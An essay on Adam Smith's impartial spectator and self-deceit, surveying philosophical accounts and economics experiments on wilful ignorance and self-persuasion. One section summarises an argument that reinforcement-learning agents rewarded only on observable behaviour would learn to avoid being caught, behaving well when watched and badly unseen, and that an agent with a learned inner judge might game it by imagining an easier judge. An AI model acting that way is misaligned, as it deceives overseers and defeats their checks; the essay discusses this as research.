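# Self-deceit and the corruptibility of an imagined impartial judge

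## What the impartial spectator is and how it judges

The impartial spectator is an imagined observer, well informed and with no stake in the matter, whose reactions determine whether a person has acted properly. Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher and economist, set out the idea in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) to explain conscience. He thought people cannot see the worth of their own conduct directly, so they imagine how it would look to someone else and feel approval or shame. He also thought this process was easy to corrupt, and he blamed self-deceit, the partial view people take of their own conduct, for half the disorders of human life.

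The same worry has come up in AI research. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Social drives 2* that the human brain rewards people for merely imagining the approval of someone they admire, and he plans to ask whether future machines should have such a drive. A machine that did would have something like Smith's spectator, and might have the same problem.

Smith's book grew out of his lectures as professor of moral philosophy at the University of Glasgow. It went through six editions in his lifetime. According to D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie, who edited it for the Glasgow edition of Smith's works (1976), only two revisions changed much: one in 1761, which answered criticism from friends, and one in 1790, shortly before Smith died. Part III, on how people judge themselves, changed a good deal in 1790.

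### From judging others to judging oneself

Smith begins by observing that nobody can feel what another person feels. A man watching his own brother on the rack learns nothing of the pain through his senses, but he can imagine himself in his brother's place, and this produces a weaker version of the feeling. Smith calls this sympathy, using the word more broadly than usual to cover fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy and resentment as well as sorrow.

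Sympathy in this sense depends more on the other person's situation than on the emotion he displays. Onlookers who don't know what provoked an angry man tend to side with whoever he is shouting at. Someone who weeps in public mostly arouses curiosity until he explains why. An onlooker can even feel what the other person does not, as when people blush for a man who doesn't realize he is being rude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy* calls Smith's account "projective" and contrasts it with David Hume's "contagion" account, in which feelings pass from one person to the next much as one vibrating string sets off another. Because a projected feeling can differ from the real one, the onlooker can judge the real feeling by comparing the two.

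Approval comes from that comparison. An onlooker approves of a man's grief when he imagines himself in the man's position and finds that he would grieve about as much. The grief seems excessive if it goes far beyond what the onlooker can share, and a man's laughter seems foolish if the onlooker is not amused. Smith allows no further standard. A person judges another's resentment by his own, just as he judges another's eyesight by his own.

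Hume wrote to Smith in July 1759 about a difficulty with explaining approval as sympathy. Approval is pleasant, but sympathy with grief is painful, so how can approving of grief consist in sympathising with it? In Raphael and Macfie's summary, Smith answered that the shared emotion may be painful, but approval is the separate pleasure of noticing that one's own emotion agrees with the other person's.

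The onlooker does not have to picture the whole case every time. Smith imagines a stranger passing in the street in deep distress, and somebody explains that the stranger's father has just died. A passer-by may be too busy to feel anything but will still approve of the grief, because he knows from experience that he would sympathise if he stopped to picture the case. A good deal of everyday moral judgment must rely in this way on what people expect they would feel, which is quicker than picturing each case but presumably easier to get wrong.

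In Smith's account, people start to look at themselves from the outside because they want sympathy. A man in trouble wants others to feel as he does, but he knows that they feel less. So he pictures his situation as they see it and calms his distress to a level they can share. Smith observes that an acquaintance calms a person more than a close friend does, and a group of strangers more still, because the person expects less sympathy from them. At this stage, the man sees himself as others do only because they are present.

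In Part III of the book, Smith makes the habit general. He argues that someone who grew up entirely alone could no more think about the merit of his own character than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror for either. Other people supply the mirror. People criticise their neighbours first, then find that their neighbours criticise them too, and so begin to ask how their own behaviour would strike them if someone else had done it. In Smith's words, "I divide myself, as it were, into two persons." One is the agent, who acted, and the other is the spectator, who looks at the act from outside and either can or cannot enter into the motives behind it. Smith calls the spectator "the man within the breast" and contrasts him with "the man without", meaning the actual people who praise and blame.

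An early reader, Sir Gilbert Elliot, objected to this in a letter that is now lost. Raphael and Macfie infer from Smith's reply that Elliot asked how conscience could ever disagree with popular opinion, let alone improve on it, if it only reflects what society thinks. Smith replied with an analogy from eyesight. From where he sat writing, a huge landscape of woods and mountains filled no more than a small window. He could still judge sizes correctly because he had learned to imagine standing somewhere else, where he could compare the mountains and the room fairly. People can correct for the nearness of their own interests in the same way, by taking up the position of a third person with no connection to either side. Because this person need not exist, the imagined spectator can be free of the ignorance and bias of real spectators.

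Smith's best-known example of the correction concerns an earthquake that swallows China. A humane European who heard the news would express his sorrow, reflect on the uncertainty of life, and sleep soundly. If he knew he would lose his little finger tomorrow, he would lie awake. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save the finger. His feelings plainly favour the finger, so something other than feeling for the Chinese must hold him back. Smith says it is the man within, who reminds him that he is one of a multitude and no better than anyone else in it.

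### Praise and praiseworthiness

Loving praise means wanting other people's good opinion, while loving praiseworthiness means wanting to deserve it, whether or not anyone ever finds out. Real onlookers can satisfy the love of praise, even when their praise is mistaken, but only a judge who knows all the relevant facts can satisfy the love of praiseworthiness. Because there is usually no such judge available, people have to imagine one.

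Smith thought human beings needed both the desire for approval and the desire to deserve it. The desire for approval alone, he wrote, could only have prompted "the affectation of virtue" and "the concealment of vice". In 1761 he wrote that conscience gets much of its authority from public opinion, even though it overrules that opinion. The last edition, of 1790, drops that remark and rests the authority of the man without (public opinion) on the desire for actual praise, and that of the man within (conscience) on the desire to deserve praise.

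In practice the two desires mix, which Smith illustrates with a lawsuit. A man who has bribed all the judges may win his case, but the verdict cannot assure him that he was in the right. If he had gone to court only to find out whether he was right, he would never have bribed them, but he also wanted to win. The imagined spectator is not perfectly steady, either. Smith concedes that when everyone else condemns a person loudly enough, the spectator acquits him only "with fear and hesitation", even if he is innocent.

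### Report, standard and verdict

In Smith's account, this procedure has three parts, though he does not list them. The inner judge receives a *report* of what the person did, why, and in what circumstances. It applies a *standard* to the report and reaches a *verdict*, which the person feels as satisfaction or shame. "Inner judge" here can mean any model, in a person or a machine, of how an ideal observer would view one's own conduct. Smith's "man within" is the original case.

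Smith holds that people judge a feeling by its propriety, meaning its fit with whatever caused it, and by its merit, meaning the good or harm it aims at. The judge therefore needs to know the motive, the provocation and the intended result as well as the act. Real observers often lack these facts, which gives the inner judge a great advantage. But Raphael and Macfie point out that someone who imagines himself as a spectator may fail to shed his partiality for himself, and in that respect the inner judge can be a worse witness than a real observer. The inner judge relies entirely on the account of the person who acted, who knows the most about the act but also has the strongest wish to see it judged well.

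The phrase "impartial and well-informed" does not specify how much the judge must know. Edward Harpham (2021), in *Conscience and Moral Rules in Adam Smith*, argues that Smith had no single ideal viewpoint in mind, and that several spectators could be equally impartial but know different amounts. Other scholars disagree. If Harpham is right, a person could choose to imagine an impartial spectator who does not know a detail that counts against them.

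The standard raises a different difficulty, because it consists of what a spectator would feel, and people learn what spectators feel from those around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a person who grows up among neighbours who despise the poor will probably imagine a spectator who despises them too, and that Smith's theory has no easy way to correct this. It compares Smith's spectator with the emotionless ideal observer of the twentieth-century philosopher Roderick Firth. Smith's spectator has no stake in the dispute, but he has feelings and judges only by them. The objection seems sound for prejudices that a whole society shares. However, someone who bends the standard for his own benefit is doing something else, since he would normally refuse a stranger the same indulgence.

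An ordinary case shows how the parts of this judgment can fail. Anna borrows a friend's coat and finds forty pounds in the inside pocket. She would like to keep the money. If she faces the facts (it's his coat and his money, and he would want the money back) and applies the rule she would apply to anyone else, she will feel ashamed of keeping it. She can avoid that shame in several ways.

She can alter the report she gives the judge. She remembers having some cash on her last night and decides that she may well have put the notes in the pocket herself. A receipt folded up with them would probably settle the question, but she throws it away without reading it. Her standard is as strict as ever, but the judge has nothing to condemn because keeping one's own money is no offence.

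Or she can accept the facts and change the standard. She admits the money is his, but reasons that friends don't keep accounts over small sums, and that he never paid her back for dinner anyway.

Anna can also avoid asking the spectator. She puts the notes in her purse, buys lunch, and thinks about the afternoon. She has avoided an unfavourable verdict rather than obtained a favourable one, but the difference is hard to feel at the time. In each case she ends up with the money and an untroubled mind, and someone who saw only her good mood could not tell how she had come by it. Sometimes Anna could not tell either, because "He'd want me to have it" may be a belief about her friend or a convenient rule about friendship, and people shift between the two.

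### Why a machine might have an inner judge

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a *reward function* returns a score, and training adjusts the system to do more of whatever scored well. A *learned model* is an internal model that the system builds from experience and uses to predict things, such as how a ball will bounce or how a person will react. An inner judge in a machine would be a learned model that predicts how a person will react, and its predictions would feed into the reward.

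*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes the reward function from the *value function*, the agent's learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. In a common type of design, the agent uses the value function to evaluate a plan, and the reward function gives its score only afterwards. The two scores can differ. For example, many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, although the drug would be intensely rewarding if they took it. In Byrnes's terms, their reward function would score the drug as good, but they refuse it because their value function, which is the one used at the moment of choice, scores it as bad.

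The case for giving a machine an inner judge begins from a defect in the usual kind of reward. Byrnes says that nearly all reward functions in the technical literature depend only on what is visible from outside, namely the agent's actions and the state of the world. If the designers penalise lying and stealing, they can penalise only the lies and thefts that somebody detects, so the agent gets exactly the training it would get from a penalty for being caught. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid being caught, and to behave well while it looks for chances to behave badly unseen. Smith had said much the same of a creature who wanted only approval. Byrnes is writing about machines that nobody has yet built, and he extends his argument to language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning.

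He thinks human beings show that reward can work differently. Someone who realises an hour after a puzzling conversation that the other speaker was complimenting her feels the pleasure then, when she is alone and only a thought has prompted it. If rewards can follow from thoughts, they can in principle follow from a thief's thought of how a secret theft would look to someone he admires, so secrecy would protect him less. An artificial agent with this type of reward would have a reason to behave well when no one was watching.

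Developers already use a similar arrangement. A reader's comment under Byrnes's companion post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, describes companies writing down principles for a language model to follow and having another language model interpret them and produce the reward. That judge is a separate system, and the model in training can influence it only through what it writes. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, the judge is part of what the agent has learned, and it keeps changing as the agent learns more. Such an agent could raise its reward by acting better, or by coming to imagine an observer who is easier to please.

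## Smith's account of self-deceit before and after acting

Smith thought that people can make their inner judge easier to please, and he describes how in Part III, chapter 4 of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Late in the previous chapter, he discusses political factions, whose members have no impartial person nearby to consult. Smith begins chapter 4 by saying that even when an impartial spectator is present, a person's selfish passions may induce "the man within the breast", his name for the inner judge, to make a report that the facts do not support.

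People examine their own conduct when they are about to act and after they have acted. Smith thinks they favour themselves both times, but more so beforehand, when a fair view could still do some good.

### Before acting

Suppose a man has written a furious letter to a colleague and is about to post it. To judge the letter fairly, he has to imagine how it would look to someone outside the quarrel. He can do this for a moment, but he is so angry that he soon goes back to his own view, in which the colleague's offence looks enormous and the letter looks restrained. Smith says that people in this state get only "instantaneous glimpses" of another person's view. Even these glimpses are a little distorted, because the man is still angry.

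Smith borrows an observation from Nicolas Malebranche, a seventeenth-century French priest and philosopher. Malebranche said that the passions all justify themselves, and seem reasonable and in proportion to their objects for as long as people feel them. If a man who is angry with a colleague stops to ask whether his anger is justified, he will compare it with his picture of what the colleague did. The anger has already coloured that picture, so he will probably conclude that it is justified.

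Knowing about the effect doesn't help much. In *Self-Deceit and Moral Philosophy*, the philosopher Samuel Fleischacker gives the example of his wife, who knows she gets cranky when she is hungry. Most days before lunch, she still insists that something around her really is annoying.

Fleischacker draws a pessimistic conclusion from the passage. He thinks passion is part of being an agent, since a perfectly cool judge would never act. He adds that trying to see past one's passions is also an action and so needs passion too, and he compares it to pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps. This seems too strong. A wish to be fair may count as a passion in this broad sense, but it doesn't move people toward the same ends as anger or greed, and Smith himself thinks that resolutions people make in their "cool hours" can restrain them later. The economist Vernon Smith (2025), in *Of the nature of self-deceit*,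 is more optimistic about the heat of the moment. He agrees that feeling overwhelms contemplation, but he argues that feelings drive rules people have learned without noticing, and that these rules serve them well.

### After acting

By the next morning the man is no longer angry and can think about his letter much as a stranger would. Smith says people can then identify with the ideal man within and judge their conduct as severely as he does. But the letter is already in the post. A fair judgment now often produces only regret, and it does not always prevent the same mistake next time.

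People seldom judge themselves fairly even after acting. Their opinion of their own character depends on how they judge their past conduct, and thinking badly of oneself is painful, so they "purposely turn away" from the facts that count against them. Smith compares honest self-examination to a surgeon operating on his own body, because both take boldness.

Fleischacker suggests that thinking badly of our past conduct hurts so much because we know we are still mostly the same people. Someone who acted contemptibly last year is probably still a bit contemptible, and it is hard to do anything, including improve, with that picture of oneself in mind. He will feel shame because he imagines other people despising him. He will also fear being punished, having to make amends, and trying to change and failing.

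Smith thinks that when looking away is not enough, people work up the old passion again so that the act still seems justified. Anna, who kept the forty pounds she found in her friend's coat, might do this. A week later he mentions that he can't pay his phone bill. The facts are now hard to avoid, so on the way home she thinks about the dinner he never paid for, and then the birthday he forgot, which had not bothered her for months. By the time she reaches her door she is annoyed with him, and keeping the money seems roughly fair. This works because, as Malebranche's observation implies, her new resentment justifies itself just as an original one would. She has put herself back in the condition of someone about to act.

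Smith writes that we "persevere in injustice, merely because we once were unjust". This means that a bad conscience can make someone behave worse. Psychologists have since run experiments on revived resentment.

Smith calls self-deceit the source of half the disorders of human life. Fleischacker argues that it can do more damage than greed, envy or cruelty because it lets people act on them. Few people set out to do something they regard as unacceptably greedy. They tell themselves that they deserve the money they are about to cheat their employer out of, and afterwards the same story keeps them from repenting. Fleischacker adds that people who rely on a flattering picture of themselves tend to turn on anyone who threatens it, a danger Smith may not have had in mind.

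Smith supports the claim only briefly, by saying that if people saw themselves as others see them, or as others would see them if they knew everything, they would generally have to reform because they could not bear the sight. This is doubtful, and the same chapter contains a counterexample. Smith describes a man who longs for revenge and knows that it is wrong. The man resolves to give it up, feels calm for a moment, becomes furious again, and finally takes revenge from a kind of despair, like someone who flees an enemy by throwing himself off a cliff. Smith says this man sees his act less clearly than he will later, but he sees it well enough to be terrified. Some of the disorders of human life must come from people like him, and others from people who know what they are doing and don't mind.

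Fleischacker takes literally Smith's remark that self-deceit is the source of half the disorders of human life. Elsewhere he goes further and reads Smith's whole theory of the self as growing out of a moral philosopher's need to explain how people deceive themselves. This reading has some merit, since people who saw their own conduct accurately would have little use for an imagined stranger to correct them. But Smith also needs the spectator because people could not form any view of themselves without others as a mirror. Self-deceit therefore explains why the spectator has to be impartial better than it explains why people need one at all.

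### The argument against a moral sense

Smith also uses self-deceit to argue against a rival theory. Francis Hutcheson, who had taught him at Glasgow, held that people have a moral sense, a special power of perceiving good and bad character somewhat as the eye perceives colour. Smith replies that if people had such a sense, they should judge themselves more accurately than they judge others, because they would perceive their own passions directly and other people's only from a distance. People actually judge themselves less accurately, so Smith concludes that they do not judge by a sense of this kind.

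Smith's own theory fits the pattern well. Someone judging a quarrel between two neighbours already sees it from outside. He has to take the same view to judge a quarrel of his own, but his passions make that hard.

A defender of the moral sense can reasonably reply, though, that being close to a thing does not always help people perceive it. For example, they stop noticing the smell of their own house. A sense that works perfectly can also be given false information. A moral sense that always condemned theft would not have stopped Anna once she decided that the notes were her own.

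Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, is a difficult case for Smith's argument. Butler believed that conscience is a natural faculty with authority over the rest of the mind, but he also wrote a well-known sermon on self-deceit, published in 1726, more than thirty years before Smith's book. In a passage that Fleischacker quotes, Butler observes that some people misjudge everything to do with themselves, yet may judge all other matters perfectly well, while others are partial only about some favourite passion or interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) reports that Butler blamed excessive self-love, which he thought makes vicious acts easier and reform harder, and that he said self-ignorance "corrupts conscience". Butler therefore accepted the fact that Smith's argument relies on but still believed in the faculty, and had to add only that self-love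 can interfere with it.

Smith's theory also needs an added explanation for self-deceit after acting. Once a passion has cooled, the theory puts a person in nearly the same position as a stranger, so people should judge their past conduct about as well as they judge anyone else's. Smith says they don't because it is painful to think ill of oneself. But the same pain could make someone turn away from the judgments of a moral sense.

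Smith's argument is stronger for judgments made in the heat of the moment. His theory gives a reason to expect these judgments to be unreliable, while the theory of an inner sense gives no particular reason to expect this. His account therefore explains one part of self-deceit better, but this falls short of the refutation he seems to have wanted.

### Where the judgment goes wrong

Smith writes that the passions induce the man within, the imagined judge, to make a false report. In a court, a witness reports the facts and a judge decides, but Smith seems to give both jobs to the man within, without saying which one the passions corrupt.

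The economist Daniel Klein tries to set out how self-deceit happens in VoegelinView's *Adam Smith on Self-Deceit*. In his example, Jim gives his impartial friend Rick his reasons for something he has done or is about to do. Rick offers good advice and perhaps disapproves. Jim then consults the man within, who gives a report that the circumstances do not support. Klein admits that it is unclear what happens at this last step. The passions may have misled the man within, put pressure on him, or changed him so that he now sincerely approves of what he used to condemn.

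Much of Smith's chapter suggests that the imagined judge is misinformed. The passions "discolour our views of things" before the act, and afterwards people avoid thinking about unwelcome facts. A misinformed judge would condemn the act if he heard the truth about it.

Smith's talk of the "violence" of the passions seems to describe pressure on the judge more than bad information. A judge under pressure knows the truth but lacks the nerve to act on it, like the spectator who hesitates to acquit an innocent man when everyone else is shouting for his conviction. Smith says less about pressure than about bad information, but the man who trembles before taking revenge may be an example, since his judge plainly still disapproves.

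Smith describes a changed judge too, although he doesn't call it that. He imagines a man of furious resentment who has never thought about killing before and now considers killing an enemy. Smith says this man would have found the killing just, and "what every impartial spectator would approve of". The man has his facts wrong, because he has exaggerated the provocation, but he has also consulted the spectator and found him in favour. Smith's theory explains this. The spectator judges by what he would feel, and he can only feel what the angry man can imagine. Someone in a rage can easily imagine more rage but struggles to imagine calm. Anna's revived resentment probably affects her judge in the same way.

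These call for different remedies. The receipt that Anna threw away would have corrected a misinformed judge. A judge under pressure might regain courage with time. Neither remedy would do much about a judge who has taken her side. For that case, Smith relies on general rules, which people form by watching how others behave.

### How one mind can deceive itself

The word "self-deceit" is odd. Klein compares it with "self-employed" and "self-appointed". A self-employed woman knows that she has a job, and a self-appointed leader knows who appointed him. But if Jim deceives himself, the victim ought to know everything the deceiver knows, so he could not be fooled.

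Philosophers divide the difficulty into two paradoxes, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In ordinary deception, one person knows that something is false and intentionally gets another to believe it. If self-deception works the same way, the self-deceiver must believe a thing and its opposite at once, which seems an impossible state of mind. This is the *static* paradox. The *dynamic* paradox concerns the attempt to deceive oneself. The self-deceiver would have to know about the trick to carry it out, but a trick normally fails on someone who knows about it.

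Smith divides a person into a judge and a person judged, but this does not remove the problem of self-deceit, because the two share one memory. The judge can be ignorant of a fact only if the person somehow avoids bringing it to mind, and the problem is to explain how anyone does that on purpose.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson kept the idea that self-deception is intentional. Encyclopedia.com's *Self-Deception* illustrates his position with a husband whose wife is unfaithful. The husband believes that she is unfaithful, or that he ought rationally to believe it. He intentionally does things to make himself believe that she is faithful, and for a time he holds both beliefs. Davidson thought this was possible if the mind has a boundary that keeps the conflicting beliefs apart. His account did not require a second self behind the boundary with its own plans, as some other philosophers'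 accounts did.

Some philosophers who think self-deceit is intentional separate the deceiver from the deceived by time instead of by a boundary within the mind. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an official who has broken the law destroys the records and writes false diary entries, knowing that she will forget doing it. A year later she reads the diary and believes it. This account avoids both paradoxes, but few people prepare so much to deceive themselves.

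Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, drops both the intention and the double belief. On his account, people deceive themselves when their motives bias how they treat evidence and so lead them to a false belief, although their evidence favours the opposite. He later added that they consciously think there is a significant chance they are wrong, and mistakenly regard their own reasoning as sound. He considers these conditions together enough for self-deception, but doesn't claim that every case must meet all of them. A mother who badly wants her daughter to have no learning difficulties may misread one school report after another without ever having to know the truth and hide it from herself.

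Critics ask why wishes don't then distort all of people's beliefs. Mele answers that it depends on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be for the person. The encyclopedia gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and does not want to learn that exploited farmers produce it, so he demands a great deal of evidence before believing it. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, being wrong would embarrass him, and he would take the evidence more seriously even though he liked the chocolate just as much.

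Smith's description of people about to act fits Mele's account of self-deception far better than Davidson's. The man with the letter has no plan to mislead himself; he is angry, and the offence looks large to him. It isn't even clear that he wants to believe anything in particular. In *Emotion and Desire in Self-Deception*, Mele leaves open the possibility that emotions sometimes bias belief without motivation playing a part, which is close to what Smith says about passions before the act.

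Smith's account of the period after the act is harder to classify. He says people "purposely" turn away and revive their hatreds "by artifice", which sounds like Davidson's husband. But Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, takes a position in between, arguing that self-deceivers end up deceived through their own intentional actions, without intending to deceive themselves.

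In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Ellen says she is doing well in biology, but she doesn't look at her test results, and she ignores an email from her teacher about her performance because the thought of reading it fills her with dread. She ignores the email on purpose, but her purpose need only be to escape the dread. Some philosophers think behaviour like Ellen's shows that she already knows the truth. Mele replies that a suspicion would be enough to explain it. A suspicion would also be enough to explain the behaviour of Smith's people, who are "ashamed and afraid" to see what they have done.

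Lynch's view seems right for the turning away but fits the artifice less well. Anna can intend to think about the unpaid dinner without intending to mislead herself, and she may feel that she is only recalling what happened. But if she noticed that she was making herself angry to feel better about the money, the anger would probably not convince her for long. Either Smith's word is a little too strong, or people are good at not noticing when they do this.

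### Sparing oneself pain or persuading others

Smith thought that people avoid examining what they have done because it spares them pain. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed instead that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. A liar may show the effort of keeping two versions of events in mind, which someone who believes his own story doesn't have to do. If the truth comes out, people may also be slower to retaliate against an honest mistake than against a lie.

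The two explanations can both be true. Trivers asks why people evolved the capacity for self-deception, and Smith asks what moves a person to use it at the time. The evolved capacity might work through the pain of thinking badly of oneself. But the explanations predict different behaviour. On Smith's account, a person has a reason to deceive himself even about an act that nobody will ever ask about, because he wants to avoid that pain. On Trivers's account, people should deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade.

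Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this at a laboratory in Munich. In their main experiment, 288 people took a short intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The experimenters told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, in brief face-to-face meetings, that they had done well. The other half knew nothing about the meetings. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were among the top two in their group, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers.

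Those who expected to persuade someone put the probability at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest. The difference was barely statistically significant, and excluding one very pessimistic person from the control group made it no longer significant. A follow-up experiment with 400 people, where the averages were 60.8% and 54.4%, makes the finding more secure.

Two people in every four are in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%. In the main experiment, the control group, who expected no audience, overrated themselves by nearly 8 points, and the prospect of persuading someone added about 4 more. Most of the overconfidence therefore appeared without any announced reason to persuade. A motive like Smith's could explain much of it, although people may also bring to the laboratory a habit of self-praise that they learned in front of audiences.

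The researchers also tested whether confidence helped contestants persuade others. Before the meetings, each contestant saw a coloured ball that gave a hint about their result. The hint was right three times in four, so some people became more or less confident by luck. Each contestant then told an "employer", in a single sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. A rise of one percentage point in private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about a third of a point. In some sessions the employers first received a short lesson in detecting lies, but a fault in the randomisation made those results hard to interpret.

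Later studies found similar effects of different sizes. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, gave 600 people an online test of 30 general-knowledge questions. Half of them wrote an essay to persuade reviewers that they had done well, then estimated how they had actually done. The other half made the estimate before they knew about the essay. Relative to their actual scores, the people who wrote the essay first gave estimates that were on average 0.82 of a question higher than the other group's. They also overrated their rank among the participants by 23 percentage points, but the other group overrated theirs by 19.

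Before starting the essay or the estimate, some participants could choose ten of their answers for the experimenters to mark. Those with an essay to write had got 80% of their chosen questions right, compared with 67% for those who had to be accurate. In the online study, this difference arose mainly because the people who wanted accuracy looked for their mistakes, rather than because the essay writers looked for flattering evidence. In a smaller laboratory version with 100 students, the essay writers did pick flattering questions. Soldà and colleagues had expected the freedom to choose to increase the effect of persuasion on people's beliefs, but found no clear evidence that it did.

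Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied the question outside the laboratory by surveying 473 competitive debaters at four international tournaments. These tournaments assign people at random to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups had the same beliefs about relevant facts. After they prepared, their beliefs differed by 7 percentage points, with each group leaning towards the facts that helped its case. The gap was still about 5 points after an hour of hearing the other side. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce the gap. More experienced debaters showed only about half the effect.

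Averaged across all the outcomes they measured, the effect was about a fifth as large as in laboratory studies. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side also got higher scores from the judges, as Trivers would expect.

These debaters had done nothing to be ashamed of and had not picked their own sides, so the pain of thinking ill of oneself cannot be the only thing that biases people's beliefs in their favour. Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to debaters collecting more arguments for their own side and failing to allow for having done so. Mele's account is compatible with this. However, these experiments are not a fair test of Smith's motive, because nobody in them had to judge a wrong they had committed.

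Trivers's critics mostly attack the premise that liars give themselves away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that people are poor at detecting lies, and other data suggesting that observers trust strong self-deceivers less. It also reports the objection that a speaker who didn't care about the truth could be just as persuasive while still knowing the facts. *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) finds that people wrongly expect the truth to be more persuasive than falsehood. If that is right, believing one's own story helps a speaker less than Trivers supposed. But a speaker who wrongly expects his lies to fail would still have a reason to want to believe them.

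## Keeping facts from the judge: chosen ignorance and selective memory

Smith wrote that people turn away from facts that would make them think badly of themselves. Anna did this when she threw away the receipt without reading it. Economists have run experiments to measure how many people make this kind of choice, at least when a few dollars are at stake.

### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had people choose between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous stranger. Option A paid the chooser $6 and option B paid him $5. The stranger's payment depended on which of two versions of the game they were playing.

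| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | divider $6, stranger $1 | divider $5, stranger $5 |
| Interests agree | divider $6, stranger $5 | divider $5, stranger $1 |

The divider knew that the two versions were equally likely but not which one was real. He could find out for free by clicking a button. If he learned that their interests conflicted, he would have to decide whether an extra dollar for himself was worth the other person losing $4. If he didn't click, he could take the $6 and hope it didn't hurt the other person.

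The researchers told a comparison group, which had no button, that their interests conflicted with the recipients'. The dividers with a button were clearly less generous than this group. According to a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 44% of those with a button never clicked it.

Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people who share fairly when the effects of their choices are clear do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to others or to themselves. They called the freedom that uncertainty gives "moral wiggle room". A divider who uses it has not changed his standard of fairness. He would probably agree that it is mean to make a stranger lose $4 so that he can gain $1, but he has avoided finding out whether he has done so.

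Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, turned this idea into a formal model in which people learn what they are like by observing what they do. If a man knowingly takes $6 and leaves a stranger with $1, he learns that he is selfish. If he takes the $6 without knowing what the stranger gets, he learns much less, because he can still believe he would have shared if he had known. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* describes the person in such models as two selves separated in time. The later self looks back with an imperfect memory, as Anna will next month when she remembers keeping some notes that may have been hers.

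Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result under double-blind conditions. In the 14 published studies for which Grossman and Hua could get the figures, the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%. They also list studies that found no effect, including one in Norway and some involving donations or trust between participants.

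The largest pooled estimate comes from *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), which combined the decisions of 6,531 people. Of these, 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by members of the team, gives the shares of generous choices as 55% with the information provided and 39% when people could avoid it.

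### Whether people mean to avoid the facts

Someone may fail to click out of boredom, confusion or inattention rather than a wish to avoid the information. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) argue in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* that the selfish choice that usually follows is weak evidence of avoidance too. A divider who hasn't clicked will give the stranger $3 on average whichever option he picks. Option B costs him a dollar and does no good that he can foresee, so even a generous person who overlooked the button would take the $6.

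Selfish people may also be more likely to choose ignorance. A divider who would take the $6 in any case has no use for the information and needs no excuse for going without it.

Neither explanation is enough by itself. The share of generous choices fell from 55% to 39%, which would not have happened if the only people who skipped the button were those who would have chosen selfishly anyway. Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis, argues against pure distraction in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. People who chose to learn the facts were 7 percentage points more generous than people the experimenters told. If clicking were a matter of chance, the two groups would have been equally generous.

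But the two explanations together fit the figures quite well, even if nobody is protecting his self-image. Suppose 55 of 100 people would share if they knew the facts and 45 would not. If 24 of the selfish people don't click because they don't care, 16 of the generous people don't click because they aren't paying attention, and everyone who doesn't click takes the $6, then 40 people stay ignorant and 39 share, exactly as in the meta-analysis. Of the 60 who click, 65% are generous, compared with 64% in Scientific American.

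The same article reports that 60% of the people who stayed ignorant chose selfishly, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If that were right, about 54% of all choices would have been generous, but the reported share is 39%. For the 39% to be right, nearly everyone who stayed ignorant must have taken the larger payment, as one would expect if option B does no foreseeable good.

*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) tested how much of people's ignorance serves as an excuse by removing the need for an excuse and seeing how many still did not click. The study had 6,421 participants, mostly online and for smaller payments. In its control condition, the divider's payment went to another stranger, so he was choosing for two other people and gained nothing either way. If he wanted to think of himself as fair, he could click and then choose fairly without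 giving up any money.

Across six studies, 62% to 73% of people stayed ignorant in the ordinary game, compared with 41% to 56% in the control condition. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference, 9 to 21 percentage points, to concern about image. This accounts for 14% to 34% of all the ignorance in the ordinary game, so most of the people who didn't click would apparently have done the same even if their image hadn't been at stake.

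People may pay less attention when their own money is not involved, so Exley and Kessler ran a version in which the divider received both payments. Someone who chose option A without looking could expect about 90 cents, compared with about $1.05 for someone who clicked first. Even so, 55% did not click. That much inattention is a reason to be cautious about reading guilt into the 40% of the meta-analysis.

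The layout of the screen made a large difference. In the usual version, people can skip the button and go straight to option A or B. When Exley and Kessler made people say whether they wanted the information before choosing an option, the share who stayed ignorant fell from 65% to 21%. In another of their studies, which used slightly different payments and gave nobody a selfish reason to avoid the facts, between 20% and 25% declined the information when asked outright. If the two studies are comparable, the ignorance that served as an excuse had nearly disappeared. People may find it hard to use ignorance as an excuse when they have had to ask for it. However, Grossman and Hua report that Larson and Capra found high levels of ignorance even when people had to actively choose it.

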